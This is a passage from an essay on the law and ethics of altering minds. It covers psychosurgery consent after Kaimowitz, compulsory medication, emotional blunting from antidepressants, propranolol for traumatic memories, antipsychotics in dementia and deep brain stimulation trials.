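The judges had already given enough reason to decide the case, but they added a constitutional argument. They reasoned that the First Amendment protects the freedom to express ideas, which would be worthless without the freedom to have them, so it must protect both. Psychosurgery often blunts emotion and deadens memory, and it can limit the ability to form new ideas. The state therefore needed a compelling reason to perform it on someone in its custody, and it had not given one. The judges reached the same result from the constitutional right to privacy, reasoning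 that if the law protects the privacy of the marital bed, it must protect the privacy of the mind at least as strongly. Lawyers and philosophers often call this a right to mental integrity, a right against interference with one's mind that parallels the right against interference with one's body.

The ruling was narrower than its language suggests. The judges expressly held that a detained patient could consent to established brain surgery, such as operations to remove a tumour or treat epilepsy. They also said that detained patients might be able to consent to psychosurgery of the kind planned for Doe, with suitable review, if it became an accepted procedure.

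### Was the ruling right?

Critics attacked each part of the reasoning. A comment in the *N.Y.U. Review of Law and Social Change*, also titled *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health*, argues that the judges confused pressure with incapacity, since confinement made Doe's consent less free without making him less able to follow an explanation. Nobody had shown that he could not understand the operation, and the study admitted only men who could.

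This seems right about understanding. But decision-making capacity also includes the ability to weigh a choice, and there was some testimony at the trial that a man who has lost his freedom comes to value his body less than people outside value theirs. Someone in that state might understand every risk on the consent form and still care too little about losing part of his brain. This partly supports the judges' point, but it does not justify presuming that every detained patient is in that state. The judges did not need that presumption, because the argument from voluntariness would have been enough.

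The argument from knowledge seems to prove too much. If scientists know too little for Doe to give knowing consent, they know too little for anyone to give it, and the operation should also be closed to patients who are not detained. The comment records the answer that Doe's lawyers gave, which is a better argument than the one in the opinion. They argued that uncertainty ruled out consent only when combined with detention, because the operation was at the limit of what researchers may try on anyone and it is especially doubtful that detained patients can agree freely.

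A more serious complaint is that a flat rule takes a choice away from people who may need it. A detained patient whose illness no other treatment has relieved might have more to gain from surgery than someone who manages at home. The best reply is that two committees had already assessed Doe's consent individually, as the defence urged the court to do for each patient. Both approved an operation to curb violence that he had not shown for 17 years, and he turned it down as soon as he could leave. A flat rule does not depend on a committee noticing pressure that the patient denies.

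Still, Rodin had set up those committees himself, so their failure is weak evidence against independent review. A flat rule does patients little harm when an operation is as unpromising as Doe's was, but the harm grows as the evidence for an operation improves. That is presumably why the judges tied their ruling to the medical knowledge of 1973.

The constitutional argument has fared worst. *The Devil's Advocate*, a column in a psychiatry and law bulletin, objects that medication, psychotherapy, schools and advertising all interfere with how people form ideas, so the argument would make much of ordinary life suspect. It also seems odd to use Doe's right to control his own mind to stop him from making a decision about it. In the judges' defence, the state was both holding Doe and sponsoring the experiment, and a right against the state gives little protection if the state can obtain a waiver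 by locking someone up. But this repeats the argument from voluntariness, and it is not clear what the First Amendment adds.

### What lawmakers did instead

*Kaimowitz* was a trial court decision, so it did not bind other states, and most of the rules that followed replaced its outright ban with layers of review. In *Aden v. Younger* (1976), the California Court of Appeal considered a state law that allowed psychosurgery only if three appointed doctors all agreed that it was appropriate and that the patient was able to consent. One challenger, whom the court called Betty Roe, wanted to have an operation without needing a committee's approval.

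The judges cited *Kaimowitz* with approval and agreed that the Constitution protects privacy of the mind. But they saw that this right could also support Roe, because a law that keeps a mentally ill person from a treatment she needs may leave her thinking less free than the treatment would. The state therefore needed a compelling reason for its committees. The judges found that it had one for psychosurgery, which was experimental and irreversible, and money paid after a lawsuit could not make up for a bad result. The state could require a committee's approval even for a patient who was competent and free to leave. The judges refused to allow the same for electroconvulsive therapy, an established treatment with less serious risks, and left that decision to the competent, voluntary patient and her doctor.

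For detained patients, the court thought that nobody could ever fully confirm that consent was voluntary. *Kaimowitz* had concluded from this that the surgery could not go ahead, whereas the California judges concluded that a committee should decide. (They struck the law down all the same, partly because it allowed surgery only when "critically needed", which they found too vague, and partly because it made doctors inform a relative. The legislature passed a similar law later that year.)

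The National Commission, whose studies of patients had found psychosurgery safer than expected, also rejected a ban. Its recommendations, which the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published in 1977, would have let surgeons operate only in hospitals where a review board had checked the surgeon's competence, the patient's suitability and the patient's consent. For prisoners, detained patients and people who could not consent, a national board would first have to find that the operation had a demonstrable benefit for the patient's condition, and a court would have to approve. The surgery would also have to take place away from the institution that held the patient. The Commission thought it unfair to deny such people a possibly useful treatment because of a presumption they could not rebut. But it accepted that confinement can weaken a person's ability to choose freely, and insisted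 that nobody should operate on an adult who objects, even if a court has found him incompetent and his guardian agrees.

The Commission had studied four operations other than the one planned for Doe, so its more favorable view of psychosurgery did not show that the Michigan judges had misread their evidence.

One commissioner, the law professor Patricia King, dissented because patients who had entered hospital voluntarily would not get a court hearing. The Commission had no data showing that they differed from detained patients in any way that mattered, and King suggested that some might have "agreed" to be admitted as part of a plea bargain. The court in *Aden* had similarly observed that a "voluntary" patient is often just one who did not formally protest.

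In England and Wales, section 57 of the *Mental Health Act 1983* requires the patient's consent for any operation that destroys brain tissue, or its functioning, to treat mental disorder. An independent doctor and two people who are not doctors must certify that the patient understands the treatment and has agreed to it. The doctor must also certify that the operation is appropriate, after consulting a nurse and another professional who have been involved in the patient's care. A detained patient can therefore have the surgery, but no relative or guardian can consent for a patient who is unable to.

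| Rule | Detained patient who agrees | Patient who cannot consent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan ruling, 1973 | No, while the surgery is experimental | No | Wayne County Circuit Court |
| Oregon law, 1973 | Yes, if a state board approves | Yes, if a guardian consents and the board approves | Department of Health, Education, and Welfare |
| California law, 1976 | Yes, if three doctors approve; people held under criminal law need a court order | No | Department of Health, Education, and Welfare |
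| National Commission's proposal, 1977 | Yes, if a hospital board, a national board and a court approve | Yes, if a guardian consents, the patient does not object and the same three bodies approve | Department of Health, Education, and Welfare |
| England and Wales, section 57 | Yes, with the certificates | No, except to save life | *Mental Health Act 1983* |

### Does the English rule cover brain stimulation?

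The *Mental Health Act 2025* made only modest changes to section 57. Under the amended section, the doctor must also certify that the clinician in charge considered the alternatives, involved the patient in the decision and took account of the patient's wishes and values. The patient must have "capacity to consent" to the treatment, rather than be "capable of understanding" it, according to the amended text in Ruck Keene's *Unofficial update to DHSC Keeling Schedule* (2026). These changes are not among the provisions that came into force on 18 December 2025, the day the Act passed, or in February 2026, as listed in Mental Health Law Online's *Legislation. Mental Health Act 2025*.

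Parliament did not add DBS to the list of operations, leaving a gap that *Deep brain stimulation and revising the Mental Health Act* (Pugh, Aziz and colleagues, 2018) had described seven years earlier. The Care Quality Commission, which oversees the Act in England, had stated that section 57 does not apply to DBS because the electrodes are not meant to destroy tissue. Doctors could therefore lawfully give a detained patient DBS for a mental disorder without consent and, for the first three months, without a second opinion. Pugh and colleagues call this ethically unacceptable for an experimental treatment with significant risks. The National Commission's 1977 definition of psychosurgery, by contrast, included implanted electrodes.

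The CQC favoured adding DBS to section 57. Pugh and colleagues object that the Act's emergency exceptions depend on whether a treatment can be reversed. Doctors may use an irreversible treatment without consent only to save the patient's life, which almost never requires a lesion. The exceptions for reversible treatments are wider. Once a patient has electrodes in place, doctors could arguably switch on the current against his will to stop him behaving violently, which is close to what the Lafayette Clinic intended for Doe. Pugh and colleagues therefore want a separate section for DBS with narrower exceptions.

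They also want a fuller test of decision-making capacity for DBS, covering whether patients can weigh information as well as understand it. The new wording of section 57 appears to introduce such a test for lesions but not for DBS.

Queensland bans psychosurgery that destroys brain tissue but allows deep brain stimulation if the patient consents and a tribunal approves. In Scotland, surgeons may operate on a patient who lacks the capacity to decide, as long as the patient does not resist.

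### Why the law treats drugs differently

A patient in England who refuses brain surgery will not get it, but a detained patient who refuses medication may well be given it anyway. CQC's *Monitoring the Mental Health Act in 2024/25* reports 405 requests for a second opinion about detained patients on medication who were able to consent and were refusing. Under the *Mental Health Act 2025*, doctors will need a "compelling reason" to override such a refusal. They will have one if no suitable alternative exists or if the patient has refused all the alternatives, so in practice the Act protects only patients who will accept some other treatment.

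The 2025 Act narrows doctors' power to skip the usual safeguards when a drug is immediately necessary to relieve serious suffering. Until the change takes effect, they can do so even if the patient has decision-making capacity. Afterwards, they may do so only if the patient lacks it.

American law also allows compulsory medication. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a prison may give antipsychotic drugs to a mentally ill inmate against his will if he is dangerous to himself or others and the treatment is in his medical interest. A panel of a psychiatrist, a psychologist and a prison official could approve the treatment without a judge, provided that none of them was currently treating him. *Sell v. United States* (2003), which concerned a dentist charged with fraud, set stricter conditions for medicating a defendant only to make him fit for trial. The government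 must have an important interest in trying him, the drugs must be medically appropriate and likely to work without side effects that would undermine his defence, and less intrusive methods must be unlikely to succeed.

The most convincing reason for the difference is that a lesion is permanent. If a panel is wrong about an inmate like Harper, another panel can stop the drug at the next review. The English Act lets patients withdraw consent at any point before a treatment is complete, which protects a patient for as long as she takes a daily tablet but can't help her once an operation is over. Antipsychotic drugs also have much better evidence than psychosurgery, and they can calm a dangerous patient within hours, so doctors may need to use them in an emergency, which is almost never true of a lesion.

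These reasons have limits. Long-term use of antipsychotics can cause tardive dyskinesia, a sometimes permanent disorder of involuntary movement, and the Supreme Court knew this when it decided *Harper*. A small modern lesion might change a patient's emotional life less than years of heavy medication would. If the worry is state control of people's minds, drugs are arguably the greater danger. The psychiatrist Frank Ervin, whose views the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare report describes, argued that a government could secretly drug large numbers of people, whereas surgery needs an operating theatre and a trained team for each person.

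## What else do drugs that dull distress take away?

Psychiatric drugs reach many more people than psychosurgery ever did. About one New Zealander in ten collected a prescription for one of the two main types of antidepressant in 2024, according to *Update on sexual dysfunction (post SSRI sexual dysfunction, PSSD)* (2026), a paper by Medsafe, the country's medicines regulator. Even a slight dulling of feeling would have a large total effect across that many people.

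### Do antidepressants blunt emotion?

Most of these prescriptions are for selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), which make nerve cells reabsorb serotonin, a chemical messenger involved in mood, more slowly. Some patients on SSRIs say they can no longer cry or no longer care about things that used to matter to them. Depression can have the same effects, so patients' reports alone are not enough to tell whether the drug is responsible.

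*Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* (Langley, Armand and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by studying 66 people who were not depressed. Of these, 32 took the SSRI escitalopram and 34 took a placebo, for an average of 26 days. The escitalopram dose was 10 mg a day for three days, then 20 mg a day, which is enough to treat depression. The volunteers then did twelve tests of thinking, emotion and decision-making.

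In one test, volunteers learned by trial and error which option usually paid off, despite some misleading feedback, and had to relearn it when the rule reversed. The escitalopram and placebo groups made about the same number of errors. The researchers then fitted a mathematical model to each volunteer's choices and estimated that reinforcement sensitivity, which is how strongly past wins and losses steer the next choice, was lower in the escitalopram group. In another test, a first choice usually led to one follow-up stage and occasionally to a different one, and volunteers could win a reward at either. People on escitalopram were less likely to repeat a first choice that had just led to a win. In the raw data, the difference came from wins that followed the unusual route, after which the escitalopram group repeated 81% of choices and the placebo group 88%. After wins that followed the usual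 route, the figures were 92% and 91%.

The drug had no significant effect on memory, attention, emotion recognition or moral judgement. On questionnaires covering mood, anxiety and personality, among other things, the only significant difference was that people on escitalopram had more trouble reaching orgasm. The volunteers did change how they played a game, but this is only indirect evidence about how much they felt. The blinding was also imperfect, since 53% of the escitalopram group thought they were on the drug, compared with 16% of the placebo group. A later brain-imaging paper, *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*, reports that escitalopram reduced learning from punishment. It appears to describe the same trial, so it is not independent confirmation.

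Barbara Sahakian, the senior researcher, said of the emotional blunting caused by SSRIs that "this may be in part how they work" (Technology Networks, *Emotional “Blunting” From Common Antidepressants Explained*). On this view, SSRIs make both bad and good events matter less through the same mechanism.

Surveys suggest that many patients on antidepressants feel emotionally blunted. In *Emotional blunting with antidepressant treatments*, Goodwin, Price and colleagues (2017) surveyed 669 people in Canada, the United States and Britain who had been on a single antidepressant for at least two months, and 46% reported emotional blunting. The screening question asked about the "emotional effects of your antidepressant", wording that encouraged people to blame the drug. De las Cuevas (2026) reviews the evidence in *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment* and reports that most estimates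 fall between 40% and just over 60%, with 71% in one international survey. He warns that people with a complaint may be more likely to answer such surveys.

Depression complicates all these figures, because losing the ability to enjoy things is one of its main symptoms. A patient who still feels flat after six months on an SSRI may be feeling an effect of the drug, or may not have fully recovered. Patients disagree about the cause. Christensen, Ren and Fagiolini (2022) surveyed adults with depression in Brazil, Canada and Spain for *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part I*. According to *Emotional Blunting in Hong Kong Patients with Major Depressive Disorder*, 45% of the 752 respondents who reported blunting said their antidepressant was stopping them from feeling their emotions in some way, while 56% blamed the depression.

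Goodwin's team tried to separate the effects of antidepressants from those of depression itself. Blunted patients with few remaining symptoms of depression scored 35 on average on a blunting questionnaire, compared with 26 for people who had recovered and come off antidepressants. The researchers took this as a sign that treatment contributes to blunting. However, patients filled in the full questionnaire only if they had already said they were blunted, and the comparison group was not selected this way, so some gap was to be expected even if the drugs don't cause blunting.

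The survey also contains some evidence against Sahakian's suggestion. The most blunted patients tended to be the most depressed, which is odd if blunting relieves depression. But most questions on the depression scale that Goodwin's team used are about lost pleasure or interest, so a patient numbed by the drug would score as more depressed even if her misery had lifted. The volunteer study makes it likely that SSRIs cause some blunting, but nobody can say what share of the 46% this effect explains.

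Not all patients mind emotional blunting. In Goodwin's survey, 37% of patients with blunting saw it as negative, 38% saw it as positive, and the rest were neutral. De las Cuevas adds that a patient may welcome blunting during a crisis, when her feelings are overwhelming, but resent it a year later, when she is well and taking the drug only to prevent a relapse.

### What should a prescriber tell the patient?

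Since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), British doctors have had to disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. Emotional blunting seems to meet this test easily, because even if antidepressants caused only half the cases in Goodwin's survey, they would still be dulling the emotions of nearly one patient in four.

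Official warnings focus on effects other than emotional blunting. None of the eleven headings in the warnings section of a US escitalopram label mentions it (NDCList, *FDA Label for Escitalopram Oxalate*). One heading covers sexual dysfunction, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved into the warnings in 2021 (Myshko, 2021, *FDA Requires New Labeling for Antidepressants*). The British National Formulary, a standard prescribing reference, lists a similar effect, apathy, as common or very common with citalopram, a closely related drug (BNF, *Citalopram*).

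Britain's medicines regulator tightened its advice on antidepressants in October 2026. MHRA's *Antidepressants* (2026) tells prescribers to discuss suicidal thoughts, and sexual dysfunction that may continue after treatment, whenever they start an antidepressant or change the dose. It does not list blunting, but there may soon be a chance to add it. Healthcare Today's *Antidepressant packaging and leaflets to be updated after extensive review* (2026) reports that the regulator is preparing a leaflet on benefits and risks for 2027, and that the body that writes England's clinical guidelines will check its recommendations. In the United States, the Department of Veterans Affairs will require its clinicians from 2027 to document a discussion of side effects, alternatives and how to stop for every psychotropic drug. Veterans under 30 will also have to sign a consent form before starting an antidepressant,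 as Psychiatric Times' *VA Expands Informed Consent Requirements for Psychotropic Medications Starting in 2027* (2026) reports. The department has not yet published the patient information to accompany these rules.

Listing "emotional blunting" as a side effect might still mislead patients. A patient who reads that a drug can cause nausea will assume that the nausea has nothing to do with the benefit. But if Sahakian is right, the treatment may help her partly by making her feel less, including about things she enjoys, and she should know that. A doctor could fairly say that many people on these drugs feel flatter, that some like it, and that researchers do not know whether the relief depends on it. De las Cuevas thinks doctors should also ask about blunting at follow-up visits, since patients may find it hard to describe or may come to regard it as normal. A patient who was desperate when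 she agreed to treatment may also weigh the relief against the blunting differently once she has recovered.

Blunting often seems to ease at a lower dose. *Emotional Blunting in Patients With Major Depressive Disorder* (Ma, Cai and Wang, 2021) reports that higher doses appear more likely to cause blunting and that most clinicians respond by lowering the dose or switching drugs. The Psychopharmacology Institute, which trains clinicians, suggests first cutting the dose by 25–50%. A dose cut can also help identify the cause, because blunting from the drug should lift, whereas leftover depression may get worse. It therefore carries some risk of relapse. A doctor who mistakes blunting for depression may raise the dose instead.

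The evidence for switching antidepressants to relieve blunting is weaker than it may appear from some of the figures. In Goodwin's survey, 33% of people on bupropion reported blunting, compared with 43–56% on most other antidepressants, but only 40 people were taking bupropion. The Hong Kong paper cites results in which blunting resolved in up to 70% of patients after eight weeks on vortioxetine. Those studies had no placebo group, and the manufacturer sponsored much of the research.

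### Should people take the sting out of bad memories?

An SSRI affects how a patient responds to whatever happens. Propranolol, an old heart drug, raised the possibility of dulling the distress attached to a single event. It blocks some of the receptors through which adrenaline and noradrenaline act. These hormones, released during a frightening experience, help the amygdala strengthen the memory over the following hours. Blocking them might therefore leave the memory in place but make it less intense.

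Cahill, Prins and colleagues (1994), in *β-Adrenergic activation and memory for emotional events*, gave volunteers propranolol or a placebo and showed them slides that told a story. In one version a car hits a boy and injures him badly, and in the other nothing much happens. A week later, the propranolol group remembered the upsetting story less well than the placebo group did, but remembered the dull one just as well.

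Trials of propranolol in patients have mostly been disappointing. In *Pilot study of secondary prevention of posttraumatic stress disorder with propranolol*, Pitman and colleagues (2002) started treatment within six hours of a trauma and continued it for ten days before tapering off. After a month, average symptom scores did not differ significantly between the propranolol and placebo groups. After three months, six of 14 patients on placebo and none of the eight on propranolol reacted strongly to an account of their trauma, as measured by signs such as heart rate. Stein and colleagues (2007) then found no benefit in a trial of 48 injured patients, and Hoge and colleagues (2012) found no overall reduction in post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) with a higher dose.

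Researchers also tried propranolol on old memories, on the theory that a recalled memory is briefly unstable and the brain has to store it again. Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet (2009), in *Beyond extinction*, taught volunteers to expect an electric shock when they saw a certain picture of a spider. The next day, some took propranolol before seeing it again. A day later, the picture no longer made them startle, though they still expected the shock. Brunet and colleagues (2018) used a similar method in 60 patients with long-standing PTSD, who took propranolol or a placebo before recalling their trauma once a week for six weeks. Both groups improved, the propranolol group more so. But Roullet and colleagues (2021) found about the same improvement with propranolol as with placebo in 66 patients, and Wood and colleagues (2015) reported three negative studies. At best, propranolol may add something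 to a treatment in which patients repeatedly revisit the memory.

The ethical argument began before most of this evidence existed. The President's Council on Bioethics, a panel that advised George W. Bush, warned in *Beyond Therapy* (2003) that such drugs could falsify memory without erasing it. The Council imagined a man who witnesses a murder and takes a pill to avoid being haunted by it. He might still remember the facts but come to see the murder as less terrible than it was. It also worried that people could use the drugs to escape guilt for their own acts, and suggested that society needs some people to bear painful memories on behalf of everyone else.

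The law professor Adam Kolber, in *Therapeutic Forgetting* (2006), replied that these concerns do not justify broad restrictions. A witness may well have a duty to remember a crime until he has testified, but the law could address that more narrowly, for instance by letting him record his evidence before treatment. Kolber thought people should have some legally protected freedom over their own memories. Henry, Fishman and Youngner (2007), in *Propranolol and the prevention of post-traumatic stress disorder*, considered some of the Council's scenarios far-fetched and thought informed consent could address the concerns about research and, if the drug worked, ordinary treatment. They were more worried that doctors would start treating ordinary bad memories as a medical problem and that drug companies would exploit this.

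Most painful memories lose their force over time, but in PTSD they do not. A drug that let a rape survivor remember the attack without reliving it would arguably make her memory more accurate, since she is no longer in danger. The Council's objection is stronger in the case of a murderer who wants to sleep better, because his distress seems to be a correct response to what he did.

### Is the medicated person still herself?

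Critics of antidepressants often say the drugs make people inauthentic. The psychiatrist Peter Kramer's *Listening to Prozac* (1993) made this a public debate with the story of Tess, a patient who recovered from depression on the SSRI Prozac. She also became more confident and sociable than she had ever been. Some months after she stopped taking the drug, she told Kramer, "I'm not myself." Kramer was struck that she identified with a personality she had known only briefly while on a drug, and rejected the one she had lived with for decades.

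Carl Elliott, a philosopher and physician, was less willing to let the patient's sense of herself decide the question. In essays including *Pursued by Happiness and Beaten Senseless* (2000), he discussed people who feel alienated from their lives, such as a suburban accountant who wonders whether there is more to life than a house and a lawnmower. An SSRI might make the accountant feel better. But if his life really is empty, his unhappiness reflects something true about it, and a psychiatrist who treats it as a symptom may help him stop noticing the emptiness. Elliott also doubted that a better personality produced by a pill would really be one's own.

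David DeGrazia objected to that last claim in *Prozac, Enhancement, and Self-Creation* (2000). People change themselves through therapy, education and religious conversion, and we don't usually think this makes them inauthentic. For DeGrazia, a new personality belongs to someone if she chose it freely and for her own reasons, and a pill can help her create it. This seems right, so taking Prozac did not by itself make Tess inauthentic. But it doesn't answer Elliott's point about the accountant, who could choose the drug freely and still be making a mistake about his life.

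Guy Kahane's *Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills* (2011) argues that people can have reasons to feel as well as reasons to act. Grief is a fitting response to the death of someone you love, much as belief is a fitting response to good evidence. A widower who takes a pill and feels nothing at the funeral has therefore failed to respond to his loss, even if he suffers less. But he also has reasons to avoid pain, and sometimes the pain may be bad enough to justify the pill.

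This argument supports treatment for many depressed people. A woman who thinks she is worthless and has ruined her children's lives usually has no good reason to feel that way, so a drug that lifts her guilt brings her feelings closer to the facts. The objection applies when an SSRI blunts her emotions in general, because it then dulls her grief when her mother dies along with her unwarranted guilt. The same is true of joy. If she feels little when her daughter gets married, she is missing something, and it would be strange to treat that loss as an acceptable side effect without asking whether she accepts it.

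One difficulty for Kahane's argument is that nobody can say precisely how much grief a loss calls for. If the widower is back at work and laughing after three months, it is hard to tell whether he has failed to respond to a reason to grieve or has recovered. The argument is therefore a poor basis for refusing a patient a drug, though it may be a good reason for her to think twice about taking it.

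### Who benefits when a patient with dementia calms down?

Tess and the trauma patients wanted relief for themselves, but a person with dementia who shouts, paces or hits out may get an antipsychotic because other people find the behaviour frightening or exhausting. She often lacks the decision-making capacity to agree or refuse.

Antipsychotics have small benefits in Alzheimer's disease. *Effectiveness of Atypical Antipsychotic Drugs in Patients with Alzheimer's Disease* (Schneider et al., 2006) compared three of them with a placebo in 421 patients who had psychosis, aggression or agitation. Between 26% and 32% of patients on each drug improved, compared with 21% on placebo, a difference that could be due to chance. In 2023 brexpiprazole became the first drug the FDA had approved for agitation in Alzheimer's disease. In the trial reported in *Brexpiprazole for the Treatment of Agitation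 in Alzheimer Dementia* (Lee et al., 2023), agitation scores fell about five points more on the drug than on placebo, on a scale from 29 to 203. The scores are based on caregivers' reports of how often the patient does things like pace, swear or hit, so a patient too drowsy to pace would score better even if she were just as frightened.

The risks of antipsychotics for people with dementia include falls, strokes and death. Schneider, Dagerman and Insel (2005) pooled 15 trials, most of which lasted only 10 to 12 weeks, and found that 3.5% of patients on the drugs died, against 2.3% on placebo. The FDA put its strongest warning on the drugs the same year. *The dementia antipsychotic withdrawal trial (DART-AD)* (Ballard et al., 2009) took care-home residents who were already on antipsychotics and switched half of them to a placebo. Two years later, 71% of the placebo group were alive, compared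 with 46% of those who had stayed on the drugs. The trial had only 165 people, so the true difference could be much smaller.

Agitation can also be a patient's only way to show that something hurts. Husebo and colleagues (2011) gave stepwise pain treatment, mostly paracetamol, to half of the 352 agitated nursing home residents in a Norwegian trial. Agitation in the treated residents fell by 17% over eight weeks compared with usual care. If a doctor had prescribed an antipsychotic instead, some of them might have become quiet and stayed in pain.

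Sube Banerjee's report for the British government, *The use of antipsychotic medication for people with dementia* (2009), estimated that each year doctors gave antipsychotics to 180,000 people with dementia, that at most 36,000 of them benefited, and that the drugs caused about 1,800 extra deaths. In American nursing homes, the official share of long-stay residents on antipsychotics fell from 24% in late 2011 to about 14% by 2019, after a federal campaign. That figure excludes residents with schizophrenia, which gave homes a reason to report more schizophrenia. The health department's inspector general found in *Long-Term Trends of Psychotropic Drug Use in Nursing Homes* (2022) that reports of schizophrenia with no matching diagnosis in the resident's medical claims rose by 194% between 2015 and 2019.

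American federal rules give nursing-home residents the right to be free from chemical restraint, meaning drugs that staff use for discipline or convenience and not because the resident's medical symptoms require them. An "as needed" order for an antipsychotic expires after 14 days unless a clinician examines the resident again. English guidelines allow antipsychotics in dementia only for severe distress or a risk of harm to the patient or others, and only at the lowest effective dose, with a review at least every six weeks.

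The American definition depends on purpose, which is hard to check. The same tablet may be treatment for a woman whose hallucinations terrify her and restraint for her neighbour who keeps the ward awake, and the nurse may not be sure which she is giving. In its 2018 report *They Want Docile*, Human Rights Watch estimated that American nursing homes were giving antipsychotics each week to more than 179,000 people without a diagnosis for which the drugs were approved. England's Mental Capacity Act adds a test that depends less on motive. Staff who restrain someone lacking decision-making capacity must reasonably believe that it is necessary to prevent harm to that person, and the restraint must be proportionate to the harm. Sedating the neighbour so that others can sleep would not meet this test.

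## Who decides how good a patient with a brain stimulator should feel?

An antidepressant takes weeks to work, and nobody can say beforehand how a patient will feel on it. With deep brain stimulation (DBS), a doctor can change a setting and sometimes see the patient's mood lift within seconds. The doctor and patient can then choose how good the patient should feel, and they may disagree.

### Who holds the controls?

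A surgeon places two or more electrodes, each a little over a millimetre thick, at a target deep in the brain. Wires under the skin connect them to a generator below the collarbone, which sends steady electrical pulses. A clinician programs the generator from outside the body, choosing which contacts on each electrode carry current and how strong, long and frequent the pulses are. For depression, the most common rate is 130 pulses a second, and settings range from 1.5 to 10.5 volts, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation Induces Antidepressant Effects by Restoring High‐Fidelity Communication*.

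Many patients also get a handheld controller, which usually lets them change the current only within limits set by the clinician. They also depend on the clinic because many generators run down after a few years, and the treatment then ends unless a surgeon replaces the generator. Ford and Kubu (2006), in *Stimulating debate*, point out that a patient may like a setting that the neurologist and the family consider a problem. They think clinics need guidelines on when to refuse a new generator because of a patient's harmful behaviour.

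The choice of which brain area to stimulate also involves a view about what the patient should feel. In 2005, the neurologist Helen Mayberg and the surgeon Andres Lozano published the first study of DBS for severe depression. They stimulated area 25, a small region of cortex that becomes active when people think of something sad. In Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*, an extract from a book by the science writer Lone Frank, Mayberg compares this to taking a foot off the brake. She thinks the current removes a constant mental pain, and that patients then have to find their own reasons for joy.

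The psychiatrist Thomas Schlaepfer stimulates the brain's reward system instead, because he thinks the inability to feel pleasure is the central symptom of depression. Mayberg expects patients treated that way to demand more and more current. Schlaepfer replies that his patients have never become hypomanic (abnormally elated and active), and that too much current only makes them feel as if they had drunk too much coffee.

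### Does it relieve depression?

The early results were very good. Four of Mayberg's first six patients had a lasting response, which usually means their symptom scores fell by about half. *Has Deep Brain Stimulation Shown Its Full Potential in Treatment-Resistant Depression?* (Puke, Rosselet Amoussou and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to 90% of patients benefited in studies without a control group, though everyone in those studies knew the current was on.

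In the first sham-controlled trials, surgeons implanted stimulators in all the patients but switched on only some of the devices. *A Randomized Sham-Controlled Trial of Deep Brain Stimulation* (Dougherty, Rezai and colleagues, 2015) tested stimulation of the ventral striatum, part of the reward system, and the fibres next to it. After 16 weeks, three of the 15 patients with active stimulation had responded, compared with two of the 14 without it. *Subcallosal cingulate deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression* (2017) tested stimulation of area 25 in 90 patients. After six months, 20% of the active group and 17% of the sham group had responded.

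By two years, 48% of the stimulation group had responded (MDedge, 2017). Few people with depression this severe recover without treatment, so the later improvement may well be real. But by then there was no sham group for comparison.

A Dutch trial by Bergfeld and colleagues (2016) reversed the order, with doctors first spending up to a year adjusting each patient's settings. After 12 months, 10 of 25 patients had responded, according to a table of trials in Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen (2017), *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment*. Sixteen patients then spent one period with the current on and another with it off, without knowing which was which. Their average depression score was 13.6 with the current on and 23.1 with it off. This is the best evidence that DBS helps some people with depression. The trial may exaggerate the benefit, because patients who had lived with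 stimulation for months could probably tell when it stopped and had good reason to fear a relapse.

*Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Shanghai trial in the same order, but leaves the comparison with sham to a separate paper. With the current on, 13 of 26 patients responded, and nine of those recovered almost completely. Depression and anxiety fell substantially. Capacity for pleasure also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. This somewhat supports Mayberg's view that relieving distress and restoring pleasure are different tasks, though the Shanghai team also stimulated part of the reward system.

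Puke and colleagues write that no regulator has approved deep brain stimulation for resistant depression, because the trial results are so mixed. The FDA has given an Abbott stimulator its Breakthrough Device designation, as Psychiatric Times' *New Study Initiated to Evaluate Use of Deep Brain Stimulation* reports, but that only speeds up review. Abbott plans to enrol 100 people in its sham-controlled trial, TRANSCEND. Mount Sinai (2025) announced the first American implant in March 2025, and the trial was still recruiting in June 2026, according to CenterWatch's *Treatment ResistAnt Depression Subcallosal CingulatE Network DBS (TRANSCEND)*.

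The evidence is better for OCD. The FDA has allowed DBS for severe cases since 2009 under a humanitarian exemption, which doesn't require proof of effectiveness. *Effectiveness of Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant OCD* (Dufault, Potvin and Patry, 2026) pooled randomised and non-randomised studies and found a significant reduction in symptoms in both kinds of study, along with large improvements in anxiety and depression.

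### Can stimulation make pain stop mattering?

In *Randomized Clinical Trial of Deep Brain Stimulation for Poststroke Pain*, Lempka and colleagues (2017) targeted the emotional side of pain instead of the sensation. They enrolled ten people with constant pain after a stroke and stimulated the ventral striatum and nearby fibres. Nine completed a blinded comparison of three months with the current on and three months with it off. The researchers had hoped to halve pain-related disability in at least half the patients but did not. Depression scores and ratings of the pain's unpleasantness improved significantly. The patients seem to have minded their pain less without regaining much of what it had stopped them doing, but this finding is tentative because only nine people completed the comparison and the trial had many outcome measures.

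A team in Oxford stimulated the anterior cingulate cortex, the region that surgeons destroy in a cingulotomy. Maslen, Cheeran and colleagues report in *Unexpected Complications of Novel Deep Brain Stimulation Treatments* (2017) that 14 of 16 patients treated from late 2011 had appreciable relief during a trial week and then received a full implant. They could still sense the pain but no longer found it aversive, and several said it felt separate from them. Their quality of life improved more than their pain ratings did.

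Six patients in the programme developed attacks that looked like seizures. In two, the attacks came only above a certain current, but that threshold fell over time until no useful setting was safe. Two others developed epilepsy that continued after doctors switched the stimulators off. One of them, a man who found the pain intolerable, had either turned up the current himself or resisted when others wanted it lower. Both later asked for stimulation to resume once doctors had treated the seizures. The team stopped offering the operation.

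Maslen and colleagues don't think these patients were necessarily making a mistake. They imagine a writer who can't concentrate because of pain and might accept seizures in order to work. They also imagine a woman who loves driving, who would lose her licence and much of what she enjoys if she had seizures. A doctor can't tell either of them whether the pain or the seizures would be worse. But a patient in severe pain may also find it hard to imagine life with seizures, so the researchers want doctors to describe that life in detail and, where possible, arrange a meeting with someone who has experienced it.

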